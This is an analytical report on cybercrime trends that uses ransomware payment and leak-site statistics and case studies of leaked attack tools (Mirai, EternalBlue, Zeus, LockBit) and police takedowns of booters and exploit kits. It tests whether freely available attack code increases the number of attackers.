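Three main data series cover ransomware as a whole. Researchers count the victims that gangs name on their leak sites and the gangs that name them, and Chainalysis estimates ransoms from payments to known cryptocurrency addresses.

| Year | Ransoms paid | Victims named | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $220 million | – | – |
| 2020 | $905 million | – | – |
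| 2021 | $983 million | – | – |
| 2022 | $567 million | – | – |
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 4,400 | – |
| 2024 | $892 million | 4,634 or about 5,300 | about 85 |
| 2025 | $820 million | nearly 8,000 | 124 |

The victim counts come from two sources. *More Ransomware Attacks but Less Ransom Payments in 2024* (Freed, 2025) gives 4,400 victims for 2023 and 4,634 for 2024, a rise of only 5%. Chainalysis uses counts from the monitoring service eCrime.ch. Those counts rose by 50% in 2025, to the nearly 8,000 victims reported in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses* (Poddar, 2026), which implies about 5,300 in 2024. The counts of ransomware groups come from the company GuidePoint Security, which recorded 46% more groups in 2025.

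Chainalysis usually revises its payment estimates upwards as it identifies more addresses. It raised its 2024 figure from $813 million to $892 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million, so the apparent 8% fall in 2025 may disappear. TRM Labs separately estimated that payments held steady at about $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

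Check Point's quarterly figures continue into 2026.

| Quarter | Victims named | Active groups | Top ten groups' share of victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 977 | 51 | 68% |
| Q3 2025 | 1,592 | 85 | 56% |
| Q1 2026 | 2,122 | 71 | 71% |
| Q2 2026 | 2,139 | 91 | 58% |
| Q3 2026 | 2,830 | 117 | 49% |

The latest row shows record numbers of both victims and groups (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Trackers disagree about the exact number of victims, but Comparitech's count for the same quarter, 2,627 claimed attacks, was also a record (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

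### Why the figures move in different directions

Gangs use leak sites to pressure victims who have not paid. When a smaller share of victims pay, the number of names on leak sites can therefore rise while the gangs' income falls. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* makes the same point.

Let *V* be the number of victims, *p* the share who pay and *m* the average ransom. The gangs' income is *V* × *p* × *m*. If they name every victim who refuses to pay and nobody else, they name *V* × (1 − *p*) victims.

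Chainalysis estimates that *p* fell from 63.8% in 2024 (a figure given in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*) to 28% in 2025. If the number of victims had stayed the same, the number of names would have doubled, because 1 − *p* rose from 0.362 to 0.72. The number of names rose by only 50%, so taken literally, these figures mean that the number of victims fell by about a quarter.

That conclusion is probably wrong, since nobody knows *p* very well. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the company's third-quarter cases ended without payment. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid, about the average for the past four years. Many of Coveware's cases involve attackers who stole data without encrypting it, and victims have less reason to pay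 when their computers still work. If Sophos is right that the rate has hardly changed, most of the growth in named victims reflects more attacks.

The victim names are not fully reliable either. The incident response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from rivals' sites in 2025. A single group can also sharply raise the count. In the first quarter of 2025, Clop named about 390 victims, roughly a sixth of that quarter's total, after exploiting flaws in one file-transfer product.

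Of the three series, the number of groups comes closest to counting attackers, but it counts brands rather than people. GuidePoint Security recorded 57% more active groups in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, while the number of victims had stayed at around 1,500 to 1,600 a quarter since late 2024. If most of the new groups had brought in new attackers, we would expect more victims. More likely, affiliates of closed services were working under other names, a pattern Check Point Research describes as common after police action. In early 2026, by contrast, the number of groups fell while the largest ones took in affiliates from those that had closed.

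Affiliate records like LockBit's are better evidence than any of these series, but they are available only for the few services that police or leakers have exposed.

### Was there a jump?

Annual ransom payments roughly quadrupled between 2019 and 2020, then stayed between about $570 million and $1.25 billion. In the interrupted time series model, this looks like a step followed by no clear trend, although one year of data before the step is far too little to fit a line.

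Ransomware-as-a-service is unlikely to have caused the jump by itself, because it had been available since 2015. Several other things changed around 2020. In November 2019 a gang called Maze began publishing data from victims who refused to pay, and others soon copied it. A few months later the pandemic led companies to set up remote access in a hurry, which gave intruders more ways in. Gangs were also switching their targets from individuals to companies, which brought in far more money per successful attack, so payments could have quadrupled with hardly any new attackers.

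CryptoLocker was already collecting ransoms in Bitcoin in 2013, without a public affiliate service. Cryptocurrency made the service model practical because developers and affiliates who had never met could receive and divide a ransom without a bank. The growth that followed probably depended on it, but criminals had been using it for years by 2020, so its arrival does not explain why payments rose so much that year.

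The effects of remote access and data theft are harder to separate, because both began within about six months of each other and the payment figures are annual. If remote access installed hastily during the pandemic had been the main cause, payments should have fallen as companies secured it. They fell in 2022 but reached a record in 2023. This is only weak evidence against the pandemic as the main explanation, because many companies kept remote working and the war in Ukraine also disrupted the gangs in 2022.

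Criminals who extort victims by stealing data do not need a developer's ransomware. Coveware describes how the Silent Ransom Group mostly gave up encryption and relied on deceiving employees, stealing data and threatening to publish it. In Coveware's third-quarter cases, "lone wolves" who belonged to no group accounted for 6%, the same share as The Gentlemen.

Some groups that name victims on leak sites do not recruit affiliates. Check Point Research describes Play and Nightspire as closed groups and SafePay as a centralised operation. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of victims named by these three groups rose from 200 to 225, while the total for all groups fell by 12%. Three groups over two quarters is a small sample, but it shows that ransomware can grow without the service model.

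Leak-site counts cannot be used to test the 2020 jump, because the sites had only just appeared. The counts have risen unevenly since 2024. Check Point's quarterly count of victims nearly tripled in two and a half years, and the number of groups more than doubled.

The number of victims rose unusually steeply in the third quarter of 2026, by 32% from the previous quarter, and groups outside the top ten accounted for nearly 80% of the increase. Of the 117 active groups, 42 had never named a victim before. These figures are consistent with an influx of new attackers, but the monthly count had already dropped from 1,042 in August to 824 in September, and a single quarter is too short to show whether the increase was lasting or temporary. New group names are also weak evidence of new people. The Gentlemen, for example, were a new name a year earlier, but their founder had already worked for four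 other services.

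## What happened when powerful attack code leaked or was given away at once?

A leak usually has a specific date, whereas Metasploit, exploit kits and ransomware services all grew over several years. When someone posts working attack code on a public website, anyone can download it for free that day, and nobody can recall the copies. If cost or lack of skill had been holding many people back, and they react quickly once that obstacle is gone, a jump in the number of attackers should be easiest to see after a leak.

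Leaks are still imperfect tests. Criminals often share code privately before it becomes public, so it is unclear when most attackers gained access. Leaked tools also tend to be famous already, which makes it hard to separate the effect of free access from that of publicity.

### Mirai and its new operators

Mirai scanned the Internet for cameras, video recorders and home routers, and tried to log in to them with common factory-set passwords. It used the devices it infected to flood targets with traffic. Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, followed it from its first scan on 1 August 2016 to the end of February 2017. They monitored 4.7 million unused Internet addresses and recognised Mirai's scans by a quirk in the messages it sent.

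Mirai took over about 64,500 devices in its first 20 hours and held between 200,000 and 300,000 in September. On 21 September it hit the website of the journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits of traffic per second, about twice the largest attack any victim had publicly disclosed until then. On 30 September Mirai's author posted the source code on Hack Forums, a public hacking site.

New operators appeared quickly. Antonakakis and colleagues grouped Mirai's control servers by the domains and addresses they shared, and found 33 groups with no overlap. One was the original botnet, so the other 32 may have been new operators who started within five months. The number could be lower, because several groups attacked the same targets and may have had the same owner. It could also be higher, because the researchers could find only servers whose malware they had captured. When they grouped the servers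 by the commands they sent, they got 93 groups.

This is the closest to a step change of any case so far. But even 93 operators would have been a small addition to the people already launching floods of traffic. The three booters Karami and colleagues studied had 6,918 paying customers between them.

It is also unclear how many of the operators were new to this kind of attack. In October 2016 a researcher known as MalwareTech suspected that two of the botnets belonged to booter services, because their attacks were so crude, according to IBTimes UK's *Mirai botnet hackers unleash cyber turf war*. Mirai's targets support that suspicion, since many were servers for games such as Minecraft and Runescape, which booter customers also often attack. If booter owners adopted Mirai, it may have given their existing customers a new way to attack.

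On 21 October, three weeks after the release, the operator of the largest new botnet attacked Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, Twitter and other sites. The botnet apparently needed little programming, as Antonakakis and colleagues found no sign that its operator had developed the code further. Another group kept adding passwords, but its botnet ranked only 19th of the 33 by size.

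### Did more operators do more harm?

The strength of a denial-of-service attack depends on how many devices one operator controls, and Mirai's operators were competing for the same devices. Mirai removed rival malware from each device and closed the ports rivals would have used to get in. If 33 operators had shared 300,000 devices equally, each would have had about 9,000. By comparison, Google counted nearly 159,000 addresses attacking Krebs's site in one minute before Mirai's code was released.

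A few operators controlled most of the infected devices. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated the size of each botnet from how often customers of a large American internet provider looked up its control servers. The three largest botnets peaked at between 36,000 and 61,000 lookups a day, and the fourth at under 10,000. Operators also attacked each other, and Mirai attacks targeted 47 of the 484 control servers.

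Competition limited the size of the botnets more than the damage they did. The attack on Dyn affected far more people than the attacks on Krebs had, probably by accident. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was targeting gaming services such as PlayStation's, which relied on Dyn. Having more operators increased the chance that one of them would hit something important.

We cannot compare the number of attacks before and after the release of Mirai's code, because the researchers began recording Mirai's commands only on 27 September. They counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets over the next five months.

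The number of infected devices rose only temporarily. It peaked at 600,000 in late November, eight weeks after the release, when some operators added an exploit for a flaw in home routers. That caused an outage at Deutsche Telekom, which soon patched its customers' routers. By the end of February only about 100,000 devices were infected, even though there were far more operators than in September. Much of the fall occurred on the networks of a few Internet providers, including one in Colombia where infections dropped by 98.5%, which suggests that some providers had taken action.

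### Mirai's descendants

About a year after the outbreak, the SANS Internet Storm Center estimated that more than 100,000 devices were still infected, though its scan counts included other malware. The original Mirai disappears when the device is restarted, so these were not simply leftovers from 2016. Griffioen and Doerr (2020), in *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things*, recorded 300 million infection attempts on 7,500 decoy devices. They concluded that Mirai and its variants would die out unless their operators kept seeding new infections. Infections that continue for years are therefore a sign that people are still running these botnets.

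Avast, an antivirus company, describes inexperienced hackers who make small changes to Mirai, build a botnet and sometimes rent it out. But counting variants overstates the number of people involved, because one person can be behind several. Avast describes one person who published the code of seven variants in 2018, and SecurityWeek reports that the security company Fortinet traced another four to a single author.

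Over time, operators found devices that their rivals were not using. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked two of Mirai's most popular descendants, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months. The two had only 0.8% of their addresses in common. Hajime used ten ways of getting into devices and Mozi fifteen, but they shared only four. Böck and colleagues suspect that operators deliberately avoid each other's exploits to have devices to themselves. The early competition therefore limited total harm less and less as operators learned to infect other kinds of devices.

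Attackers still use Mirai's code. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) describes four prevalent variants controlled by different actors. Hackread's *Mirai Malware Evolves into Hundreds of Variants Driving Botnet Growth* cites figures from Spamhaus, which tracks botnets, showing that botnet activity rose by 26% in the first half of 2025 and 24% in the second. That amounts to about 56% over the year. Hackread attributes much of the increase to Mirai, but growth nine years after the code's release must have other causes too. One is probably the supply of easy targets, since Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* finds that attackers still widely exploit devices with default passwords.

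### EternalBlue and WannaCry

On 14 April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a collection of Windows exploits it had allegedly stolen from the US National Security Agency. One of them, EternalBlue, attacked a flaw in Windows file sharing. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many computers did not have it.

Fortune (2017) reported two warnings from the same day. A security executive expected that within about an hour "any attacker can download simple toolkit to hack into Microsoft based computers", and a blog warned that script kiddies would be active over the Easter weekend while many defenders were away.

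Mass infection followed within days. Researchers scanned the Internet for DoublePulsar, a leaked backdoor that attackers installed with exploits such as EternalBlue. One company, Below0Day, found 30,626 infected computers on 18 April and 56,586 on 21 April, according to SC Media. BinaryEdge, another company, counted 106,410 on 21 April and 183,107 three days later. BinaryEdge's count for 21 April was almost twice Below0Day's, but both companies saw rapid growth. By the time WannaCry struck in May, the total had passed 400,000, according to Check Point Research (2017).

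These are counts of infected computers, and Check Point Research says it is unknown whether one attacker or several infected them. A single attacker who automated the leaked tools could have produced the whole increase. At least one established criminal seems to have adopted the tools. Trend Micro's *Malware Using Exploits from Shadow Brokers Leak Reportedly in the Wild* (2017) reports that by 25 April the ransomware program AES-NI had a version called "NSA Exploit Edition".

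WannaCry, a ransomware worm that spread using EternalBlue, broke out on 12 May, four weeks after the leak. It caused a huge jump in victims but not in attackers, since a single group could release the worm and it then spread by itself. The US government later blamed North Korea, whose hackers were already experienced.

Metasploit's version of EternalBlue came out only after WannaCry had struck. But two outside researchers had been developing it in public, and on 27 April one of them posted a recording of the exploit's network traffic. WannaCry contained text that matched their work. Their employer, RiskSense, said in a statement published by Rapid7 (2017) that the attackers might have copied the recording but had not used any code from the Metasploit module. Building the worm took considerable skill even though the NSA's exploit was free, because the attackers had to write their own program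 to send the traffic and make it work with DoublePulsar. RiskSense considered this much harder than replaying a recording.

### The Zeus leak

Zeus was a kit for building malware that stole bank log-ins and altered what victims saw on their bank's website. It cost roughly $5,000, according to eWeek, until its source code became widely available in May 2011. Several security companies predicted more attacks.

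*Why Them?* (Tajalizadehkhoob, Asghari and colleagues, 2014) tested this prediction with about 11,000 sets of instructions that Zeus users sent to infected computers between January 2009 and March 2013. The instructions specified which websites to target. Each botnet had its own encryption key, so the researchers could count botnets by counting keys.

| | Before the leak (28 months) | After the leak (22 months) |
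|---|---|---|
| Botnets active only in this period | 1,334 | 712 |
| Average per month | 48 | 33 |

The number of new botnets fell by about a third when the Zeus code leaked and became free. Eighty-seven botnets were active both before and after the leak. The number of websites under attack averaged about 600 a month and stayed below a fairly steady ceiling throughout. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues concluded that the market for Zeus attacks had not expanded as experts had predicted it would.

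Counting botnets is not the same as counting attackers, since one person can run several. But the count should have included novices who were just trying out the code, as long as they got a botnet running. About 62% of the botnets in the study were active for only one day.

The fall may be partly an illusion. Programmers used the leaked code to build new products such as Citadel, and some Zeus users may have switched to products that the study did not capture. *The Lifecycle of Peer to Peer (Gameover) ZeuS* (Stone-Gross, 2012) dates GameOver, a private version of Zeus, to October 2011. GameOver no longer needed central servers to send out instructions, so it would have been harder to track in this way. Investigators believe that Zeus's original author ran GameOver. If so, one of the most successful programs based on the Zeus code did not depend on the leak.

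The Zeus leak also changed less than the price suggests. Older or more limited versions had already been free, as Hutchings and Clayton (2017) point out in *Configuring Zeus*. Users of any version still had to infect computers and write instructions for each bank's website, which took skill. However, Hutchings and Clayton found people sharing, selling and stealing these instructions on criminal forums. In 2008, for example, someone who had Zeus but no instructions asked for help and received a list of 162 targets the same day. After the leak, sellers began offering Zeus by subscription, which suggests that many customers wanted someone else to run it even though the code was free.

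Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues suggest that the real limit was a shortage of money mules, people who receive stolen money in their own bank accounts and pass it on. Free code did not ease that shortage. One bank told the researchers that it let some fraudulent transfers go through to identify the mules.

### Hidden Tear, ransomware published as a lesson

In August 2015 the Turkish security researcher Utku Sen published the source code of Hidden Tear, a simple ransomware program, to show beginners how such software worked. It encrypted files only in a folder named "test". Sen later said he had weakened the encryption to make the program a "honeypot for script kiddies", according to SecurityWeek.

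Novices did use Hidden Tear. Securelist's *Hidden tear and its spin offs* reports that by early February 2016 the antivirus company Kaspersky had found 24 spin-offs in addition to those already known. Many were badly made, and Tripwire considered more than a dozen of them script kiddies' experiments. Some sent the decryption keys to example.com, a placeholder address that the attackers did not control. Another program, Cryptear, saved its key in a text file and then encrypted that file along with the victim's files. In both cases, victims could lose their files even after paying.

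This is unusually direct evidence that free code attracts unskilled attackers, because their mistakes are visible in the programs. It suggests that they arrived slowly and in small numbers, since the count was a few dozen programs in six months and one person could have made several. The count would miss novices whose programs never reached a victim or an antivirus company, but they would have done little harm.

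Sen removed Hidden Tear and a related program, EDA2, from the code-sharing site GitHub after someone blackmailed him, but Security Intelligence reports that new versions kept appearing. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* reports that there are hundreds of known variants and that Sen has apologised. Sen had put weaknesses into EDA2's control software so that he could recover victims' keys, but this failed when criminals used the code for a program called Magic.

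### The Babuk and LockBit leaks

In September 2021, an operator in the Babuk ransomware group leaked the group's source code, which included a version for ESXi, software that runs many virtual computers on one physical machine. An attacker who encrypts that machine can disable all of them at once.

Uptake of the leaked Babuk code was slow. SentinelOne's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten families of ESXi ransomware based on it, which emerged between the second half of 2022 and the first half of 2023, about ten to twenty-one months after the leak. SentinelOne thinks the code helped groups that lacked the expertise to write such a program themselves, but the groups that used it were not necessarily new to crime. Dark Reading's *Multiple Ransomware Groups Adapt Babuk Code to Target ESXi VMs* links a few of the families to major groups such as Conti, which already employed programmers.

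The LockBit leak a year later lowered the skill requirement much further. In September 2022 two Internet users published LockBit's builder, a program that produces customised ransomware without any programming. By August 2023 Kaspersky had found 396 different LockBit samples, 312 of them made with the leaked builder, according to The Hacker News' *LockBit 3.0 Ransomware Builder* (2023). In 77 samples the ransom note did not mention LockBit, which suggests that outsiders made them. Some named other groups, such as Bl00dy and Buhti.

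Most samples used the builder's default settings or changed them only slightly. Kaspersky's researchers took this as a sign of urgency or laziness. We would also expect it from novices, but experienced intruders have little reason to change settings that work. The number of outsiders is also uncertain, because an outsider who kept LockBit's name would look like an affiliate, and one person could make many samples.

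Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future told The Record that the company had identified 88 "new" kinds of ransomware in the first four months of 2023. Most reused code from Babuk, Conti, LockBit and others. Without a comparable figure from before the leaks, it is hard to say whether they produced more groups or just saved groups from writing their own software. Ransom payments roughly doubled from 2022 to 2023, but 2022 was an unusually poor year for the gangs, and the builder did not help anyone break into a network.

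People kept using the builder. Securelist, Kaspersky's research site, later described attacks with it in Russia, Italy, Guinea-Bissau and Chile, probably by unconnected attackers. LockBit forbade attacks on Russia and its neighbours, but it could not enforce that rule on people who had simply downloaded the builder.

### The six releases compared

The last column gives the most likely effect on the number of attackers. There is no direct count of attackers before and after any of these releases.

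| Release | What became free | Speed of uptake | Known or likely users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeus, May 2011 | Source code of a banking malware kit | New products within months | Malware developers and their customers | No visible rise; slow spread through new products |
| Hidden Tear, August 2015 | Simple ransomware | A few dozen spin-offs in six months | Many novices | Slow spread |
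| Mirai, September 2016 | Source code for building a botnet | Major attack by a new operator in three weeks | Botnet operators, including inexperienced ones | Small step change in operators; burst of infections |
| EternalBlue, April 2017 | Windows exploits and a backdoor | Tens of thousands of infections in four days | Existing criminals and a state | Burst of victims; no clear rise in attackers |
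| Babuk, September 2021 | Ransomware source code | Mostly ten months or more for ESXi | Ransomware groups, some established | Slow spread |
| LockBit, September 2022 | Point-and-click ransomware builder | Hundreds of samples within a year | Smaller groups and unaffiliated attackers | Probably some new attackers; too little data to identify a step |

The two fastest cases, Mirai and EternalBlue, involved code that could break into computers by itself. Mirai also found computers to infect, so its operators had little to do except choose whom to attack. In the other four cases, users had to get the malware onto victims' computers some other way, and then persuade people to pay or move stolen money out of a bank.

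## What happened to attacks when a popular tool disappeared?

A police seizure or sudden closure takes a tool away overnight, whereas a leak makes one available to everyone. If users needed the tool to attack, attacks should fall when it disappears and stay down until they find or build a substitute. The size and duration of the fall therefore indicate how much users depended on the tool.

Suppose one service carries out 40% of all attacks of some kind and closes overnight. If all its customers have another way to attack, the total hardly changes. If none do, the total falls by 40% and stays there. If half switch the same day and the rest take two months, the total falls by 20% and then recovers over those two months.

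The fall in attacks after a police takedown can overstate how much attackers depended on the tool. Police publicise their operations, so customers of other services may also stop for fear of arrest. A quick recovery doesn't show that novices can attack without a booter (a DDoS-for-hire service), because they may have switched to a rival one.

### Booters and their customers

Booters are the clearest case of attacks by people with no skill, because the customer only has to choose a target, a type of attack and its length. Many booters use reflection, in which their servers forge the victim's address on small requests to badly configured machines, which then send much larger replies to the victim. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that a typical attack lasts five to ten minutes. Such attacks are often too weak to shut down a major site, but they can cut off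 a home connection. Customers have used booters to knock opponents out of online games and to disrupt school exams.

Leaked logs show how busy individual sites were. The figures in the table come from *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), except the daily averages, which are calculated from those figures.

| Booter | Period of the log | Attacks | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
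| booter.io | March to September 2014 | 285,414 | 1,700 |
| vDOS | May to July 2016 | 169,845 | 2,000 |
| Webstresser (incomplete log) | October 2017 to February 2018 | 412,059 | 3,100 |

Webstresser had 151,000 registered users and was behind more than 4 million attacks, according to the news site Verdict. If 14% of those users paid, the same share as at the booters Karami and colleagues studied, it had roughly 20,000 customers.

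In April 2026 police in several countries acted against booter users, using seized databases with more than three million accounts (The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026)). The number of attackers must be far smaller, since many accounts never paid and one person can have accounts at several booters. But if 14% of the accounts paid and each customer had three paying accounts, there would still be 140,000 customers. By comparison, exploit kits probably had a few thousand paying customers, and LockBit had 194 affiliates.

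### Five falls in attacks, 2016 to 2018

Collier and colleagues used two sets of data. One came from honeypots that imitated the badly configured machines booters use for reflection, and so recorded who was under attack. The other was the running total of attacks that many booters display on their websites. They modelled the weekly honeypot counts from June 2016 to April 2019 with a negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary more than pure chance would produce. In simplified form, the model is

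*log E[Y(t)] = a + bt + s(t) + cI(t)*

where *E[Y(t)]* is the expected number of attacks in week *t*, *b* is the trend and *s(t)* allows for the time of year. *I(t)* is 1 during the weeks affected by an event and 0 otherwise, so the model assumes that the effect ends. Because the model uses logarithms, the proportional change is *eᶜ* − 1. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, *c* was −0.393, which means 32% fewer attacks than expected.

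They found five significant falls. The last column multiplies each fall's size by its length to show how many normal weeks' worth of attacks did not happen.

| Event | Booters closed | Average fall | Length | Weeks' worth of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | None directly | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing in the vDOS case, December 2017 | None | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
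| Police seize Webstresser, April 2018 | The largest | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author, October 2018 | None | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, December 2018 | Seven | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The loss of the largest booter on the market had little effect on its customers. Closing a section of a forum had a much greater effect, although the booters that advertised there kept their servers. Customers needed to find a working booter and compare it with others, and many did so on the forum.

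The fall in 2016 has another possible explanation. Mirai's source code had appeared on the same forum four weeks earlier, and Mirai floods its targets directly, without reflection. If some operators switched to Mirai, their attacks would have disappeared from the honeypot data even though they continued.

Attacks fell after both court cases, even though neither closed any booters. This suggests that fear or publicity can reduce attacks without any change in the tools available, but the timing could also be coincidence. Collier and colleagues looked for dips in the data first and then matched them to events. With more than a dozen police actions and court cases in under three years, some would fall near a dip by chance. The researchers are cautious about cause and effect, and note that other events may have disrupted the market around the time of the Mirai sentencing.

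After Webstresser was seized, attacks fell in the United States, France, Germany and Poland but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. These differences between countries make it less likely that the changes coincided with the seizure purely by chance.

The December 2018 operation closed two of the three largest booters, and the third ended up with about 60% of the market. Some smaller booters stopped working properly because they could not handle the influx of customers, so part of the ten-week fall may have been due to a shortage of capacity. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues examined five months of traffic from a major Internet exchange and two Internet providers, and also found only a temporary reduction. One of the seized booters soon returned under a new domain.

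Between these falls, attacks grew steadily, with a trend in the model of about 1% a week, or 68% a year. Some evidence from Britain suggests that new customers drove the growth. From December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency bought Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that such attacks were illegal. The slope of the trend in attacks on British targets fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the slope for American targets rose from 5.3 to 6.8. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new users out. A comparison of two countries over six months is limited evidence, but if this inference is right, the number of novices was climbing gradually years after booters first became available.

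### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. It seized 13 more in May 2023. The National Crime Agency also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them they were breaking the law.

Police redirected the seized domains to a page that Vu and colleagues hosted so they could study the visitors. Only about 2% of visits came through a proxy or similar service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor. By comparison, more than 60% of transactions at one cryptocurrency-laundering service came through such tools. Some visitors were probably just curious about the seizure, but the figures fit customers with little technical knowledge.

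Of the 48 booters taken down in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters taken down in the second wave came back, typically in about two days. The returning sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the originals.

Vu and colleagues measured attacks with two networks of honeypots, alerts from customers of the security company NETSCOUT, and the booters' own counters. The table gives rough weekly totals before and after the first wave. The percentages are derived from their regression coefficients, which adjust for trend and season. An asterisk marks results that are not statistically significant. UDP attacks include reflection attacks and are the kind most closely associated with booters. The last column gives the change at Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

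| Data | Weekly attacks, before and after | First wave, December 2022 | Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch honeypots | 45,000 → 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 → 40,000 | −43% | +24%* |
| NETSCOUT, UDP attacks | 100,000 → 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| NETSCOUT, TCP attacks | 300,000 → 240,000 | −1%* | −20% |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million → 45 million | −13% | −9%* |

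The booters' totals are more than a hundred times NETSCOUT's. NETSCOUT leaves out minor attacks, but the gap is so large that the booters' figures are more useful for showing whether attacks rose or fell than for showing how many there were.

UDP attacks fell in every dataset after the first wave and recovered within about six weeks. But two of the datasets show almost the same fall a year earlier. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that declines around Christmas are common and treat their estimate as an upper bound on the takedown's effect. They also chose the length of the affected period partly by trying different start and end dates, which tends to make an effect look more certain than it is.

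The second wave had no significant effect in any dataset. The AmpPot estimate was a fall of 33%, but the margin of error ranged from a fall of more than half to a slight rise, so a moderate effect remains possible. The other three datasets show no sign of a fall.

Vu and colleagues found that the recovery came mainly from small new booters, while the two largest booters, which accounted for over half of the self-reported attacks, survived both waves. At least a quarter of the addresses that visited the seized sites had visited more than one, so many customers already knew of alternatives. Although they relied entirely on booters, they could easily switch from one to another.

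The number of attackers may have fallen for longer than the number of attacks. A small group of heavy users could have restored the weekly total while many casual customers gave up. The lasting loss of web traffic fits this explanation, as do the posts on Hack Forums, where users began to talk about the risk of arrest and rarely claimed that booters were legal. But traffic to the old booters would also have fallen if customers had moved to new ones, and the study did not count customers across the whole market.

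Booters were still operating in 2026. The eight domains seized in Alaska that April included two services that each claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day (U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* (2026)).

### The end of Blackhole

Russian police arrested the author of Blackhole, the leading exploit kit, in October 2013. Cisco Talos' *Sweet Orange exploit kit was new king* reports that Blackhole was last common on 9 October and then declined to almost zero. MPack's users had carried on with old copies, but many Blackhole customers could not, because they depended on its author for servers as well as new exploits.

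Blackhole had lost most of its reach before the arrest. In each quarter of 2013, Microsoft measured what share of the computers running its security software encountered the kit.

| Quarter | Computers that encountered Blackhole |
|---|---|
| January to March | 0.88% |
| April to June | 0.35% |
| July to September | 0.17% |
| October to December | 0.17% |

The rate fell by about 80%, all of it before October. It stayed level in the last quarter despite the collapse Cisco saw, perhaps because hacked websites still carried the kit's code. Trend Micro's count of active kits peaked in 2013, so customers may have been leaving for rivals all year.

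The best-known figure for the effect of the arrest is a fall of 87%, but Cisco's staff differed on what fell. Cisco (2014) said it was the total number of active exploit kits. In IT World Canada's *New malware exploit kits flooding market, says Cisco*, Levi Gundert of Cisco said it was traffic from Blackhole, and described an "explosion" of new kits. If the figure refers to Blackhole alone, we can't use it to judge whether Blackhole's customers stopped attacking.

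Incidents that the security company SilverSky counted among its customers fell from July to September 2013, then rose above the July level by December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Demise of Blackhole Created Only a Temporary Vacuum in Exploit Kit Incidents* (2014). The article credits the Blackhole arrest with the September low, which is impossible because the arrest came in October. Incidents rose in the months after it. However, the most common incident in that half-year was a scan for weak web servers, which is not a substitute for an exploit kit, so the total is weak evidence of what Blackhole's customers did next.

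### Angler's disappearance

By early 2016, a kit called Angler accounted for about two thirds of exploit kit traffic, according to SecurityWeek's *Exploit Kit Activity Down 96% Since April* (2016). Angler vanished on 7 June. Researchers suspected a connection with the arrest in Russia of some 50 people associated with the Lurk malware.

Many customers moved to a kit called Neutrino, some of them before Angler closed. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* (2016) reports that Neutrino began spreading the ransomware CryptXXX, until then seen only with Angler, on 11 May. By mid-June, CryptXXX delivered by Neutrino made up to 75% of the remaining kit traffic. Malwarebytes' *A look at the Angler-less exploit kit scene* (2016), written about ten days after Angler disappeared, also found that Neutrino had mostly filled the gap, though the kits RIG, Magnitude and Sundown were active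 too.

But Proofpoint found that total kit traffic had fallen by 96% since early April. If Angler had two thirds of the traffic, its closure would have cut the total by only about 67%, even if none of its customers had moved to other kits. The other kits must therefore have lost at least 88% of their own traffic, and more if they gained customers from Angler. One of them, Nuclear, had closed in the spring, soon after researchers published an account of its operations. Proofpoint also noted that two major groups seemed to be suspending their campaigns instead of moving fully to Neutrino. So a few large customers could have caused much of the fall, and traffic figures are not enough to tell how many smaller ones gave up.

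Exploit kit traffic did not recover later that year. Proofpoint's *The Storm After the Calm* (2016) reports that kit activity in the third quarter was 65% lower than in the second and 93% below its January high. Neutrino led for about three months, then reportedly became available only to selected criminal groups, and RIG took over, according to a Microsoft review reposted by Vulners.

### Arrests, safer browsers and the end of Flash

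Exploit kit activity recovered after Blackhole's author was arrested. Proofpoint compares the low activity of late 2016 with "the peaks of 2015", which came two years after the arrest. Activity did not rebound similarly in the months after Angler disappeared, although rival kits were available both times.

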